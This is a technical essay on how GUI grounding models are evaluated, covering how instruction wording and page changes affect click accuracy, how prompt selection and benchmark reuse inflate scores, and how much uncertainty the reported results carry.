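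The three models tested have 7 billion parameters each and come from one family. Further training on GUI data turned Qwen2.5-VL-7B into UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks turned that model into GTA1-7B. The three share an architecture, so differences between them should come from training. Each model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the table averages the two results.

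| Model | Direct, normal size | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, normal size | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

On the original pages, the models found 87% to 93% of the targets when direct instructions named them, but 35% to 66% when relational instructions gave their position. Their published scores on ScreenSpot-v2, between 88.8% and 92.4%, do not reflect this gap. UI-TARS-1.5-7B does better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on direct instructions but worse on relational ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training on GUI data improved the model's ability to match names to elements and weakened its spatial reasoning.

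Step-by-step reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5-7B's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 points to 48.7. It made GTA1-7B worse in every condition, perhaps because that model had learned to answer with coordinates alone.

### Working through GTA1's four scores

GTA1-7B's results make a complete two-by-two table.

| | Normal size | 70% zoom | Cost of zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 points |
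| Relational | 65.8% | 57.8% | 8.0 points |
| Cost of relational wording | 27.0 points | 31.4 points | |

The first and last scores, 92.8% and 57.8%, differ by 35.0 points, but they don't show which change caused the drop. The other two scores show that relational wording alone lowers the score by 27.0 points and zoom alone by 3.6. These add up to 30.6 points. The remaining 4.4 are interaction, because zoom lowered the score more when the model also had to work out a position.

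It would be risky to conclude much from those 4.4 points. The interaction is 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and −0.7 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. With 390 steps, and given how often GTA1's answers changed, the margin of error on its 4.4 points could be as large as 5.5 points. The result also depends on whether the effect is measured in points or in odds. Zoom lowers GTA1's odds of a correct answer by 36% with direct instructions and by 29% with relational ones, so in terms of odds the drop is slightly smaller for relational instructions.

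The wording effect is much larger than the zoom effect on either scale. But shrinking a web page is a small change compared with moving to unfamiliar software, so this doesn't mean wording generally matters more than the domain.

A 70% zoom changes both the target's position and its size. Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been before the zoom, and they conclude that the models remember where elements usually appear at a fixed scale. But the zoom also roughly halves the target's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so an equally imprecise click is more likely to miss. Counting clicks on the old position separately from near misses would show which explanation accounts for more of the drop in accuracy.

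### Changed answers and lost accuracy

A model can give many different answers after a change and still have almost the same score. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each answer on an altered page with the answer on the original. If b answers go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right, and there are n pairs, then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n, net loss = (b − c) / n

The table combines all three models, both kinds of instruction and both reasoning modes, which makes 4,680 pairs for each change.

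| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| Style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Small text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Zoom and style changed about the same number of answers, but the gains and losses from style nearly cancelled out. Zoom produced a statistically significant drop in 9 of 12 comparisons, style in one and small text in none. The style result therefore matters little for predicting a software agent's average score after a website redesign. It matters more if the agent has to press one particular button every day, because the redesign may make it miss that button.

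Some flips would probably occur without any change to the page. Wang and colleagues report UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average accuracy on the original pages as 63.0% in one place and 63.3% in another, so its answers seem to vary a little between runs. Running every model twice on the original pages would give a baseline flip rate to subtract.

In the relational comparisons, the wording can change along with the style because the program chooses the nearby element after altering the page. For example, reordering the buttons can turn "above 'Email'" into "below 'Name'". An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the nearby element on the original page and dropping any item for which the relation no longer holds after the change.

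### Rewording that makes the same screens easier

New wording can also raise scores. Xie, Deng and colleagues wrote a second set of instructions for the 564 items in OSWorld-G, intended for a reader with almost no experience of computers. They replaced references to an element's function with descriptions of its appearance and position. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon "on the right of the 'search settings' bar". Scores generally rose, although the screens and targets stayed the same.

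Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, give figures for both sets of instructions. RISE is their own 8-billion-parameter model, built on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B.

| Model | Original instructions | Refined instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 70.6% | 75.2% | 4.6 points |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 69.7% | 74.1% | 4.4 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 66.3% | 69.3% | 3.0 points |
| MAI-UI-8B | 60.1% | 68.6% | 8.5 points |
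| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.0% | 64.2% | 8.2 points |

RISE's pair of scores is the most reliable, because the same researchers ran both tests. RISE found 26 more targets with the refined instructions. The other rows rely on published scores, which may come from runs with different settings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score falls by 17.5 points on text matching and rises by exactly 17.5 on element recognition, which looks more like a difference in how two papers grouped or labelled the items than an effect of wording.

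RISE gained about 5 points on items that depend on matching text or recognising elements, and 2.7 points on fine-grained manipulation, such as placing a cursor between two characters. We would expect a smaller gain on fine-grained manipulation, since a clearer description doesn't make a tiny target easier to hit.

*Zoom to Essence* (2026) reports a related result for a system that uses a language model to refine each instruction before it searches the screen. Without this step, scores fell on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, particularly for a 3-billion-parameter model. Smaller models may benefit more from clear wording.

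Because the wording matters this much, scores should be reported with the name of the instruction set. *GUI-Perturbed* lists UI-TARS-1.5-7B's OSWorld-G score as 64.2% without mentioning refinement, while *RISE* gives 64.2% for the refined instructions and 56.0% for the originals. Comparing that 64.2% with another model's score on the original instructions would overstate UI-TARS-1.5-7B's relative performance by about 8 points.

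Like GUI-Perturbed's relational instructions, the refined example contains a spatial relation, "on the right of". But it also describes the icon, so a model has two ways to find the button. GUI-Perturbed removes the target's name and leaves little besides its type and position. Spatial language may therefore be harmless, or even helpful, when the model doesn't have to depend on it.

### Names, functions and positions in UI-Vision

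*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 desktop programs and reports separate scores for basic, functional and spatial instructions. A basic instruction gives a short label, such as "Actions". A functional one describes what the element does, such as "Save the current document or data" for a save button. A spatial one is a question such as "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"

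The table adds two models to theirs, JEDI-7B from Xie, Deng and colleagues and UI-Venus-7B from Xie, Tian and colleagues.

| Model | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-7B | 36.1% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| JEDI-7B | 32.3% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% |
| UGround-v1-72B | 27.9% | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 20.1% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| SeeClick | 9.4% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

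Describing an element's function instead of giving its label halves SeeClick's score but raises UI-TARS-7B's by 4 points. Training is a likely reason for the difference, since Nayak and colleagues point out that recent GUI models were trained on functional descriptions.

*UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of explicit instructions, which mention an element's visible features, with implicit ones. UGround scored 65.8% on explicit instructions and 47.1% on implicit ones. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on both kinds, scored 72.0% and 67.9%. The implicit group includes both descriptions of function and descriptions of position, so these scores don't show which of the two is harder.

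Spatial instructions lowered the score of every model in the table by almost half or more. However, the groups differ in more than wording. The spatial group has 1,935 items, compared with 1,772 in each of the other two, and includes more items from creative software such as Blender, where models do worst. To correct for the mix of software, we can weight UI-TARS-72B's spatial score for each type of software by the number of basic items of that type. This raises its overall spatial score from 14.7% to 15.4%, so the mix explains less than 1 point of a gap of almost 17. The spatial targets could still be smaller or more crowded than the others within each type of software.

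### Is unfamiliar phrasing a confound or part of the task?

A relational instruction is likely to be less familiar to the model and takes more steps to follow. To click on "the button above 'Email'", a model has to find "Email", look in the right direction and pick out a button. GTA1-7B's 27-point drop could come from little practice with such phrases, which would be a confound, or from difficulty with these steps, which an evaluator wants to detect.

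Whether relational wording is a confound depends partly on the claim. If the claim is that a model can handle unfamiliar websites, the wording is a confound, and the evaluator should use the same kind of instruction on familiar and unfamiliar sites. If the claim is that the model can follow whatever instructions people give it, unfamiliar phrasing is part of the task, because clicking the wrong button fails the user even if the model would have understood a different sentence. The distinction matters most for claims about spatial understanding, since the model might have the skill and fail only because of the phrasing.

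Part of the drop occurs because the model has to find two things, the landmark and the target. If GTA1-7B finds a named landmark as reliably as a named target, and errors in the two steps are independent, it would complete both steps 0.928 × 0.928 = 86.1% of the time, which accounts for about 7 of the 27 points. The same calculation accounts for 11 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 42 points and 8 of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 56. The rest could come from misunderstanding the relation, from unfamiliar phrasing or from ambiguity, since a form may have several buttons above "Email". The manual review should have removed most ambiguous instructions, and testing people on the relational instructions would show how many remain.

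The models' written reasoning gives some clues about whether the wording caused a failure. When an instruction asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", one model correctly wrote that this was "Interactions", then clicked on a link to the right. It had understood the phrase but failed to locate the link it had named. Sorting a random sample of failures this way would show how often the wording was the problem.

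Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on up to 25,000 examples from the program that had written the test instructions, but its scores did not improve. If unfamiliar phrasing were the whole problem, we might expect this training to help. However, they adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, and the largest training run lowered its accuracy on direct instructions, so the training method may explain the lack of improvement.

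### What paraphrases can settle

A paraphrase that preserves the meaning changes the wording without requiring a new skill. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of OSWorld-G's refined instructions, then checked by hand that each was unambiguous and kept the original meaning. They scored models on all four wordings.

| Model | Original wording | At least one of four | All four |
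|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% |

Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded with some wordings and failed with others on 17.4% of the items. BiGrounder-4B, the same model after training that included varied instructions for the same element, did so on 14.8%. As with GUI-Perturbed's flips, some of this variation might appear even if the models answered the same wording four times.

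These totals also limit how much the paraphrases can have lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's average score. In the worst case, as few paraphrases as possible worked whenever only some wordings did. The three paraphrases would then average 58.7%, 6.6 points below the original wording. They may even have averaged more than the original.

A loss of at most 6.6 points is small compared with the 27 to 56 point drop from relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed, so unfamiliar phrasing is less likely to explain most of that drop. However, the two results come from different models and screens, and GPT-4o's paraphrases may be close to the phrasing in public GUI training data, some of which GPT-4o also wrote.

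A better test would use paraphrases within GUI-Perturbed's own design, with several instructions for the same button on the same page:

| Instruction | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Click on 'Submit' button" | Nothing (the reference) |
| "Press the button labelled 'Submit'" | New wording |
| "Click on 'Submit' button, above 'Email'" | A relation that the model can ignore |
| "Click on the button above 'Email'" | A relation that the model needs |
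| "Find 'Email' and click the button directly over it" | The same relation in other words |

If accuracy falls on the third instruction, the relational phrase is causing the drop, because the name alone is enough to find the button. If the model does well on the first three and equally badly on the last two, it probably lacks the spatial skill. A large difference between the last two would suggest that it has at least some of the skill but depends on particular phrasing. The evaluator should also have the model click on "Email" itself, to check that it can find the landmark.

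### Larger models and other kinds of screen

GUI-Perturbed's results come from three small models of one family, tested only on web pages. Its templates also produce wording that people might rarely use, such as "the button above 'Email'" for a button clearly labelled "Submit", so the drop may overstate how often users would see such failures. Mind2Web is a public collection that developers use for training (JEDI's training data includes some of it), so a model may already have trained on the original pages. If so, altering them could remove an advantage as well as introduce a difficulty.

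*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on spatial instructions. Its 994 items come in pairs that share a screenshot and a landmark. Changing "left" to "right", for example, moves the correct answer to another element. A model that always clicks on the most prominent element can therefore get at most one item of each pair right. About half of the pairs also differ in other words, such as the verb.

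Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.3%, GPT-5 26.5% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B 22.0%. On a checked subset, people chose the right element 96.9% of the time, but they had only two candidates to choose from, while the models had to locate the element on the whole screen. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores may not describe the current ones.

Most failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding the relation. Clicks landed outside both candidate elements on 60% to 92% of items. When a click landed on one of the two, it was the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. The choice was close to chance for inside and outside, and for whether a pop-up covered an element; all the items for these two relations use computer-generated screens.

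When Jahin and Parvez drew numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. This suggests that GPT-5 could usually apply the relation once it no longer had to locate the elements. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 31% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two marks, so there may have been a problem with its answers or with how the evaluation parsed them.

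Every model scored close to zero on the 290 items from real desktop screens. Small targets could explain much of this, as could errors in converting coordinates, since Jahin and Parvez found anomalies in some models' coordinates. Unlike GUI-Perturbed's experiments, their main experiments have no condition that names the target directly. Adding one for the same elements would show how many of them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could click on without working out a spatial relation.

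## Keeping the benchmark held out during development and after publication

A benchmark without a training split usually has no validation split either. Someone who tests a model on ScreenSpot-Pro still has to choose a prompt, an image size, a way to parse the model's coordinates and perhaps a number of zoom steps. If they try several options on the test items and keep the best, they have used the test for development, and the score is no longer a clean measure of transfer. After publication this happens on a larger scale, because every developer can see the items and adjust their models to raise their scores.

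### Choices that a score can hide

Perez, Kiela and Cho described this problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had used a much larger labelled set to choose their prompts and settings. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful of examples, those prompts performed barely better on average than randomly chosen ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with the larger set. Some of the reported ability had therefore depended on labels that researchers had not counted among the examples.

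In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed how much such a choice can matter. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and separators, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. That model is old, but newer models may be sensitive too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMBench-GUI doubled when Feizi and colleagues ran it in agent mode.

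Other choices have smaller effects. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ScreenSpot-Pro scores varied by about 1% when they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Scores varied by about 3% between adjacent checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. A developer who tests many checkpoints and publishes the best score could therefore gain a few points without having a better model.

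Readers often cannot tell which choices a developer made. Zhang and colleagues found that many papers did not document their evaluations well enough to repeat them. They compared only models whose published scores they could reproduce to within 5%, which excluded some well-known models.

### The gain from picking the best prompt

Suppose two prompts would be equally accurate over an unlimited number of items. An evaluator tries both on ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 items and finds that on 237 of them (15%), one prompt gets the item right and the other doesn't. By chance, one prompt will typically get about 15 more of these items right than the other (the square root of 237). If the evaluator reports the higher score, it will be about 0.4 percentage points too high on average.

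The gain grows with the number of prompts. For k equally good prompts, it is roughly:

expected gain ≈ m_k × √(d / 2n)

Here n is the number of test items and d is the share of items on which any two prompts disagree. m_k is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The table uses d = 15% for both ScreenSpot-Pro and CUActSpot, Zhang and colleagues' 206-item benchmark.

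| Prompts tried | Gain by luck on ScreenSpot-Pro | Gain by luck on CUActSpot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

These gains are small, but so are many reported leads. Leading models score about 95% on ScreenSpot-v2, so their prompts probably disagree on fewer items. With d = 5%, the best of ten prompts would still gain about 0.7 points by luck. Yuan and colleagues found a median lead of 1.15 points in recent papers. A developer who tries ten prompts for their own model and one for each rival could get more than half of such a lead by luck.

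Prompts also differ in quality, so part of the improvement from choosing the best one is real. To measure that part, an evaluator can choose the prompt on half the items, score it on the other half, then repeat with the halves swapped and average the two results.

Selection matters less when the differences between models are large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores that are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the amount of reasoning the model does. If OpenAI tried five effort levels whose results differed on 4% of ScreenSpot-Pro's items, luck would add about 0.4 points to the highest score. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, which was 15.8 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The bigger problem is that someone who runs the model at another effort level may get a lower score than the reported one.

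### Making the choices on other data

An evaluator can avoid the problem by making every choice on a different dataset. *Bel* (2026), for example, samples several clicks from a model and uses thresholds and a second model to select one. The researchers set the thresholds on a development set and used them unchanged on ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro. They treated the rival selection methods the same way, so their own method had no extra tuning.

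They also used a prompt and a test script released by the developers of GUI-R1, another GUI model. With the script's default of one answer per item, three models scored within 0.3 points of their published results on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is good evidence that the set-up matched. The researchers then computed a 95% interval for their method's lead over each rival by repeatedly resampling the test items. Every interval excluded zero, though the lowest began at only 0.6 points. The researchers resampled single items instead of whole screenshots, so the true intervals for ScreenSpot are probably a little wider.

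The development data should resemble the target in the ways that affect the choice. A number of zoom steps that works on phone screens may be wrong for a 4K monitor, and a bad choice would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. An evaluator preparing for ScreenSpot-Pro could label a hundred or so large screenshots from other professional programs. Labelling them takes much less work than building a training set and leaves all 1,581 test items unused during development.

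If no suitable data exists, the evaluator can write several reasonable prompts in advance, run them all and report the average and the range. This avoids favouring a model that happens to do well on one prompt, and the range shows how much the wording matters. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, the same approach would mean reporting a score for each effort level.

The evaluator should then run the final test once. If the run exposes a fault that makes the score useless, such as coordinates on the wrong scale, the evaluator should fix it, run the test again and disclose both runs. Looking for such faults beforehand, on screens from outside the benchmark, is better because an evaluator who has seen a disappointing score will search harder for faults than one who has seen a good score.

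### ScreenSpot-Pro's scores since its release

ScreenSpot-Pro came out in 2025, and the models available then did very badly on it, with GPT-4o scoring 0.8%. The table shows some later results, with the two oldest models for comparison.

| Date of the model or method | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | SeeClick | 1.1% |
| October 2024 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| August 2025 | UI-Venus-72B | 61.9% |
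| December 2025 | UI-Venus-72B with ZoomClick | 73.1% |
| 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming | 80.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 with cropping | 87.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra without tools | 92.7% |

The 80.1% and 87.9% come from a list of published results in *MHVF* (2026). OpenAI also reports 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it tested as Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

Much of this progress is real, but not all of it comes from better models. *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents ZoomClick, a search method that has a model choose a point, crops the screenshot around that point and repeats the process up to a fixed number of times. ZoomClick added 11.2 points to UI-Venus-72B's score without any training. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports similar results for SPARK, which inspects selected parts of the screen and added 13.9 points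 for Qwen3-VL, 16.1 for UI-TARS and 25.2 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Scores for OpenAI's models vary so much that their test settings must have differed. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot-Pro* leaderboard lists GPT-5.2 at 86.3%, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% when Zhang and colleagues tested it. The still later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% without tools. Grounding is very unlikely to have got 40 points worse between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Differences in tool use and in how large screenshots were shrunk are more plausible explanations, so a history of scores should include the settings for each one.

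The benchmark's rules settle only some of these choices. *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* specifies greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable next piece of text, and an average that weights every item equally. It also lists all 23 applications and three operating systems, mostly with version numbers. A developer can therefore collect training screens from Photoshop 2020 or Stata SE 16 without copying any test items.

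### The gap between ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision

Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision to look for signs that developers had aimed their training at ScreenSpot-Pro. Both benchmarks cover professional desktop software, but ScreenSpot-Pro came first and is better known, so we would expect models trained with it in mind to do worse on UI-Vision. Many recent models scored over 20 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, while the gap was smaller for most older models and for GPT-5.4. The table shows six of Zhang and colleagues' 21 entries.

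| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | Gap | UI-Vision as a share of ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 9.0% | 9.9 points | 48% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 31.1% | 12.9% | 18.2 points | 41% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 61.9% | 36.8% | 25.1 points | 59% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 40.7% | 25.1 points | 62% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 37.4% | 33.7 points | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 37.9% | 6.6 points | 85% |

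Zhang and colleagues caution that the gap is not direct evidence of overfitting. It could also come from the design of the benchmarks, the software they cover or the mixture of data each model trained on.

The last column gives another reason for caution. OS-Atlas-7B scored only 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it could not have had a gap of 20 points. The newer open models in the table score slightly higher on UI-Vision, as a share of their ScreenSpot-Pro score, than the two older ones. The comparison by odds is mixed. The odds of a correct answer on ScreenSpot-Pro are 2.4 and 3.0 times those on UI-Vision for the two older models, 2.8 times for UI-Venus-72B and MAI-UI-8B, and 4.1 times for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct. So the gap has clearly widened in points, but not by other measures, where the evidence is less clear.

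UI-Venus-7B scored 50.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 26.5% on UI-Vision. UI-Vision's spatial instructions, on which models do badly, explain part of this gap. Without them, the model's UI-Vision score rises to 34.5%, and the gap falls from 24 points to 16.

GPT-5.4 stands out by every measure, but its small gap may come from an unusually low score on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Vision's screens have a lower resolution, so shrinking the screenshots would lower scores less there. The 86.3% listed for GPT-5.2 suggests that GPT-5.4 could have scored much higher on ScreenSpot-Pro with other settings, which might have made its gap as large as those of the open models.

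Settings also affect scores on UI-Vision. Jiang and colleagues list UI-Venus-72B at 25.5% before zooming, 11 points lower than in Zhang and colleagues' table. Using the lower figure would widen the model's gap from 25 points to 36.

Newer systems still score much lower on UI-Vision than on ScreenSpot-Pro. SPARK's best reported scores are 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 44.7% on UI-Vision. Xie and colleagues' GroundGUI-8B scored 63.9% and 38.3%, even though the last stage of its training used screens from many of UI-Vision's applications. That result suggests that UI-Vision is simply harder.

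### Adding data on common software

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of training data more directly. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Phi-Ground-Any, on synthetic data for clicking, dragging and drawing. They then trained it further on clicking tasks only, using screenshots of common software that an earlier project had collected through Bing searches. These screenshots may overlap with both benchmarks.

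| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 26.3% | 41.5% |
| UI-Vision | 15.8% | 29.7% |
| CUActSpot | 44.4% | 36.5% |

Scores rose by about 14 or 15 points on the two older benchmarks but fell by 8 on CUActSpot, which includes dragging and drawing and requires less knowledge of particular programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks are sensitive to the training data. Many items in those benchmarks require software knowledge. For example, even a person can't follow an instruction to click Photoshop's dodge tool without knowing what the icon looks like.

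Although the model's overall score on CUActSpot fell, its score on ordinary interface elements, such as buttons, rose from 44.7% to 52.6%, which fits three more correct answers out of 38. The losses came in text, tables, drawings and photographs. Training only on clicks may have made the model worse at dragging. Scoring CUActSpot's clicking tasks separately would help to test this.

The experiment shows that a developer can gain 15 points on ScreenSpot-Pro by adding the right kind of screens to the training data, but such a gain is weak evidence that the model has improved on other programs.

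### Training on the benchmark's own inputs

Some researchers openly train on a benchmark's test items without the answers. In test-time training, they update a model's parameters using the inputs it is about to be tested on. For GUI grounding, these inputs are the screenshots and instructions, without the correct boxes.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, began with a method that needs no training. They sampled 64 answers to each instruction, counted how many covered each pixel, and took the largest region with the highest count as the final answer. On ScreenSpot-v2, this voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 80.11% to 83.57%.

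They then used agreement as a reward for training. For each instruction, the model gives 16 answers, and each answer earns:

reward = average votes per pixel inside the answer's box / highest votes for any pixel

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are the same box around one button and the other four are the same box around another. Each of the 12 gets a reward of 12/12 = 1, and each of the four gets 4/12 = 0.33. Training makes the majority's answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. After about 40 training steps on ScreenSpot-v2's inputs, the model scored 85.14%. Voting alone had provided 3.5 points of the 5-point gain.

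Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, rely on the model's confidence instead. Their method samples 16 answers, selects the one whose coordinates the model assigns the highest probability, and trains the model to avoid answers far from that point. They reason that a distant click is almost certainly wrong, while a nearby one may or may not be right. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised accuracy from 88.1% to 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 24.9% to 33.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

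The model has trained on examples from the target dataset, so these scores don't measure zero-shot domain transfer. Without the boxes, it can't memorise the annotators' answers, but it can adapt to the benchmark's screen sizes, software and phrasing. Liu and colleagues disclose this, describing their method and its closest rival as "trained on test sets". They also trained separately for each benchmark, so the CANL-7B scores in each column of their results come from a different set of parameters.

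The method could still be useful, for example to a company that has thousands of unlabelled screenshots of its own software and wants a model that adapts to them. To estimate how well the adapted model would work on later screens, an evaluator can train on half of a benchmark's inputs and test on the other half. If the claim is about new software, all items from the same application should be in the same half. The comparison should include the original model with voting, since voting uses the same inputs and changes no parameters.

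Small differences in set-up matter here as well. Du and colleagues report a starting score of 80.11% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ScreenSpot-v2, while Liu and colleagues list 82.1% for the same model. This gap of about 2 points is larger than the 1.6 points that training added beyond voting in Du and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence that reuse can do little harm

Repeated use doesn't always ruin a test. Researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 in 2019 to check whether this had misled them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test,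 the later gains should have shrunk on the new images. The near-perfect line that Miller and colleagues later found for 219 ImageNet models supports this conclusion.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on part of a test set. The researchers compared those scores with scores on a hidden part of the test set.

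We can apply Recht and colleagues' reasoning to the GUI results, with UI-Vision as a rough substitute for a new test. Among Zhang and colleagues' 20 entries other than GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.9, and each additional point on ScreenSpot-Pro goes with about 0.6 points on UI-Vision. So most of the progress on ScreenSpot-Pro was not specific to its items. The slope is below 1, which might mean some of the progress was specific to them, but a harder benchmark could produce the same slope.

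The evidence from ImageNet is reassuring about one kind of reuse, choosing between models by their test scores. Most of those models were trained on the same images, whereas developers of GUI models choose their own training data and can collect screens from the applications on ScreenSpot-Pro's list. ScreenSpot-Pro also has far fewer items than the 50,000 in the ImageNet set that researchers usually report results on, so luck has a larger effect on which model scores best.

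### Private tests and fresh items

A private test prevents developers from training on its items if someone else holds the test. OpenAI reports scores on several internal tests, including a set of design tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.4%. Other companies can't train on those tasks, but OpenAI can use the scores to choose between versions of its models, and outsiders can't check the items for faults.

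An independent organisation avoids that conflict, but to test a closed model it must usually send the screenshots and instructions to the developer's servers. The correct boxes stay secret, but Liu and colleagues gained 8.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro using only the inputs. The organisation therefore needs an agreement that the developer will not keep the inputs, and should limit how often each developer can submit a model. It should also keep part of its list of applications secret, because a developer can prepare for a known application without seeing any items.

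Fresh items are easier for outsiders to trust, since the builders can publish them after testing. OpenAI took a similar approach with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because older flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version.

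Not all 61 points can be attributed to prior exposure. Some of the new flaws may not allow the attack that the test requires, so even a perfect system might score below 100%. Limits on run length also affected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run at similar settings that hit fewer limits.

New items must therefore be about as hard as the old ones, which the builders can check by testing people on both sets. Re-sorting old items doesn't make them held out again. Jiang and colleagues made GUIZoom-Bench by grouping ScreenSpot-Pro's items according to when UI-Venus-72B first found the target while zooming. This is useful for studying zoom methods, but a model that has trained on ScreenSpot-Pro's items has also trained on GUIZoom-Bench's. The grouping also affects comparisons with UI-Venus-72B, since the hardest group contains only items it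 never got right under that procedure.

For ScreenSpot-Pro, two new sets of items would help to separate the possible effects of reuse:

| Items | What a lower score than on the original items would suggest |
|---|---|
| New screens from the same applications | The model or its settings fit the original items too closely |
| New screens from other professional applications | If the first set shows no drop, the model relies on familiar software |

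Both sets should use the original resolution and instruction style. With 400 items in each, an evaluator could detect a large drop but not a 1-point advantage from choosing the best prompt.

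## Judging how far the result extends

JEDI-7B, a GUI grounding model, scored 54.1% on the 564 items in OSWorld-G. A different 564 items from the same source would probably have changed the score slightly, while another benchmark, with other software and annotators, might have changed it a lot. Confidence intervals in research papers usually cover only the choice of items, which is often the smaller of these two uncertainties.

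### Uncertainty about the items

A score of 54.1% on 564 items means 305 correct answers. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval for a score p on n items is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For JEDI-7B, the 95% confidence interval is 0.541 ± 1.96 × √(0.541 × 0.459 / 564), or 54.1% ± 4.1 points (50.0% to 58.2%). Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

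The formula works poorly for small groups and for scores near 0% or 100%. JEDI-7B refused 4 of OSWorld-G's 54 refusal items, for which the formula gives an interval from 0.4% to 14.4%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts, runs from 3% to 18%.

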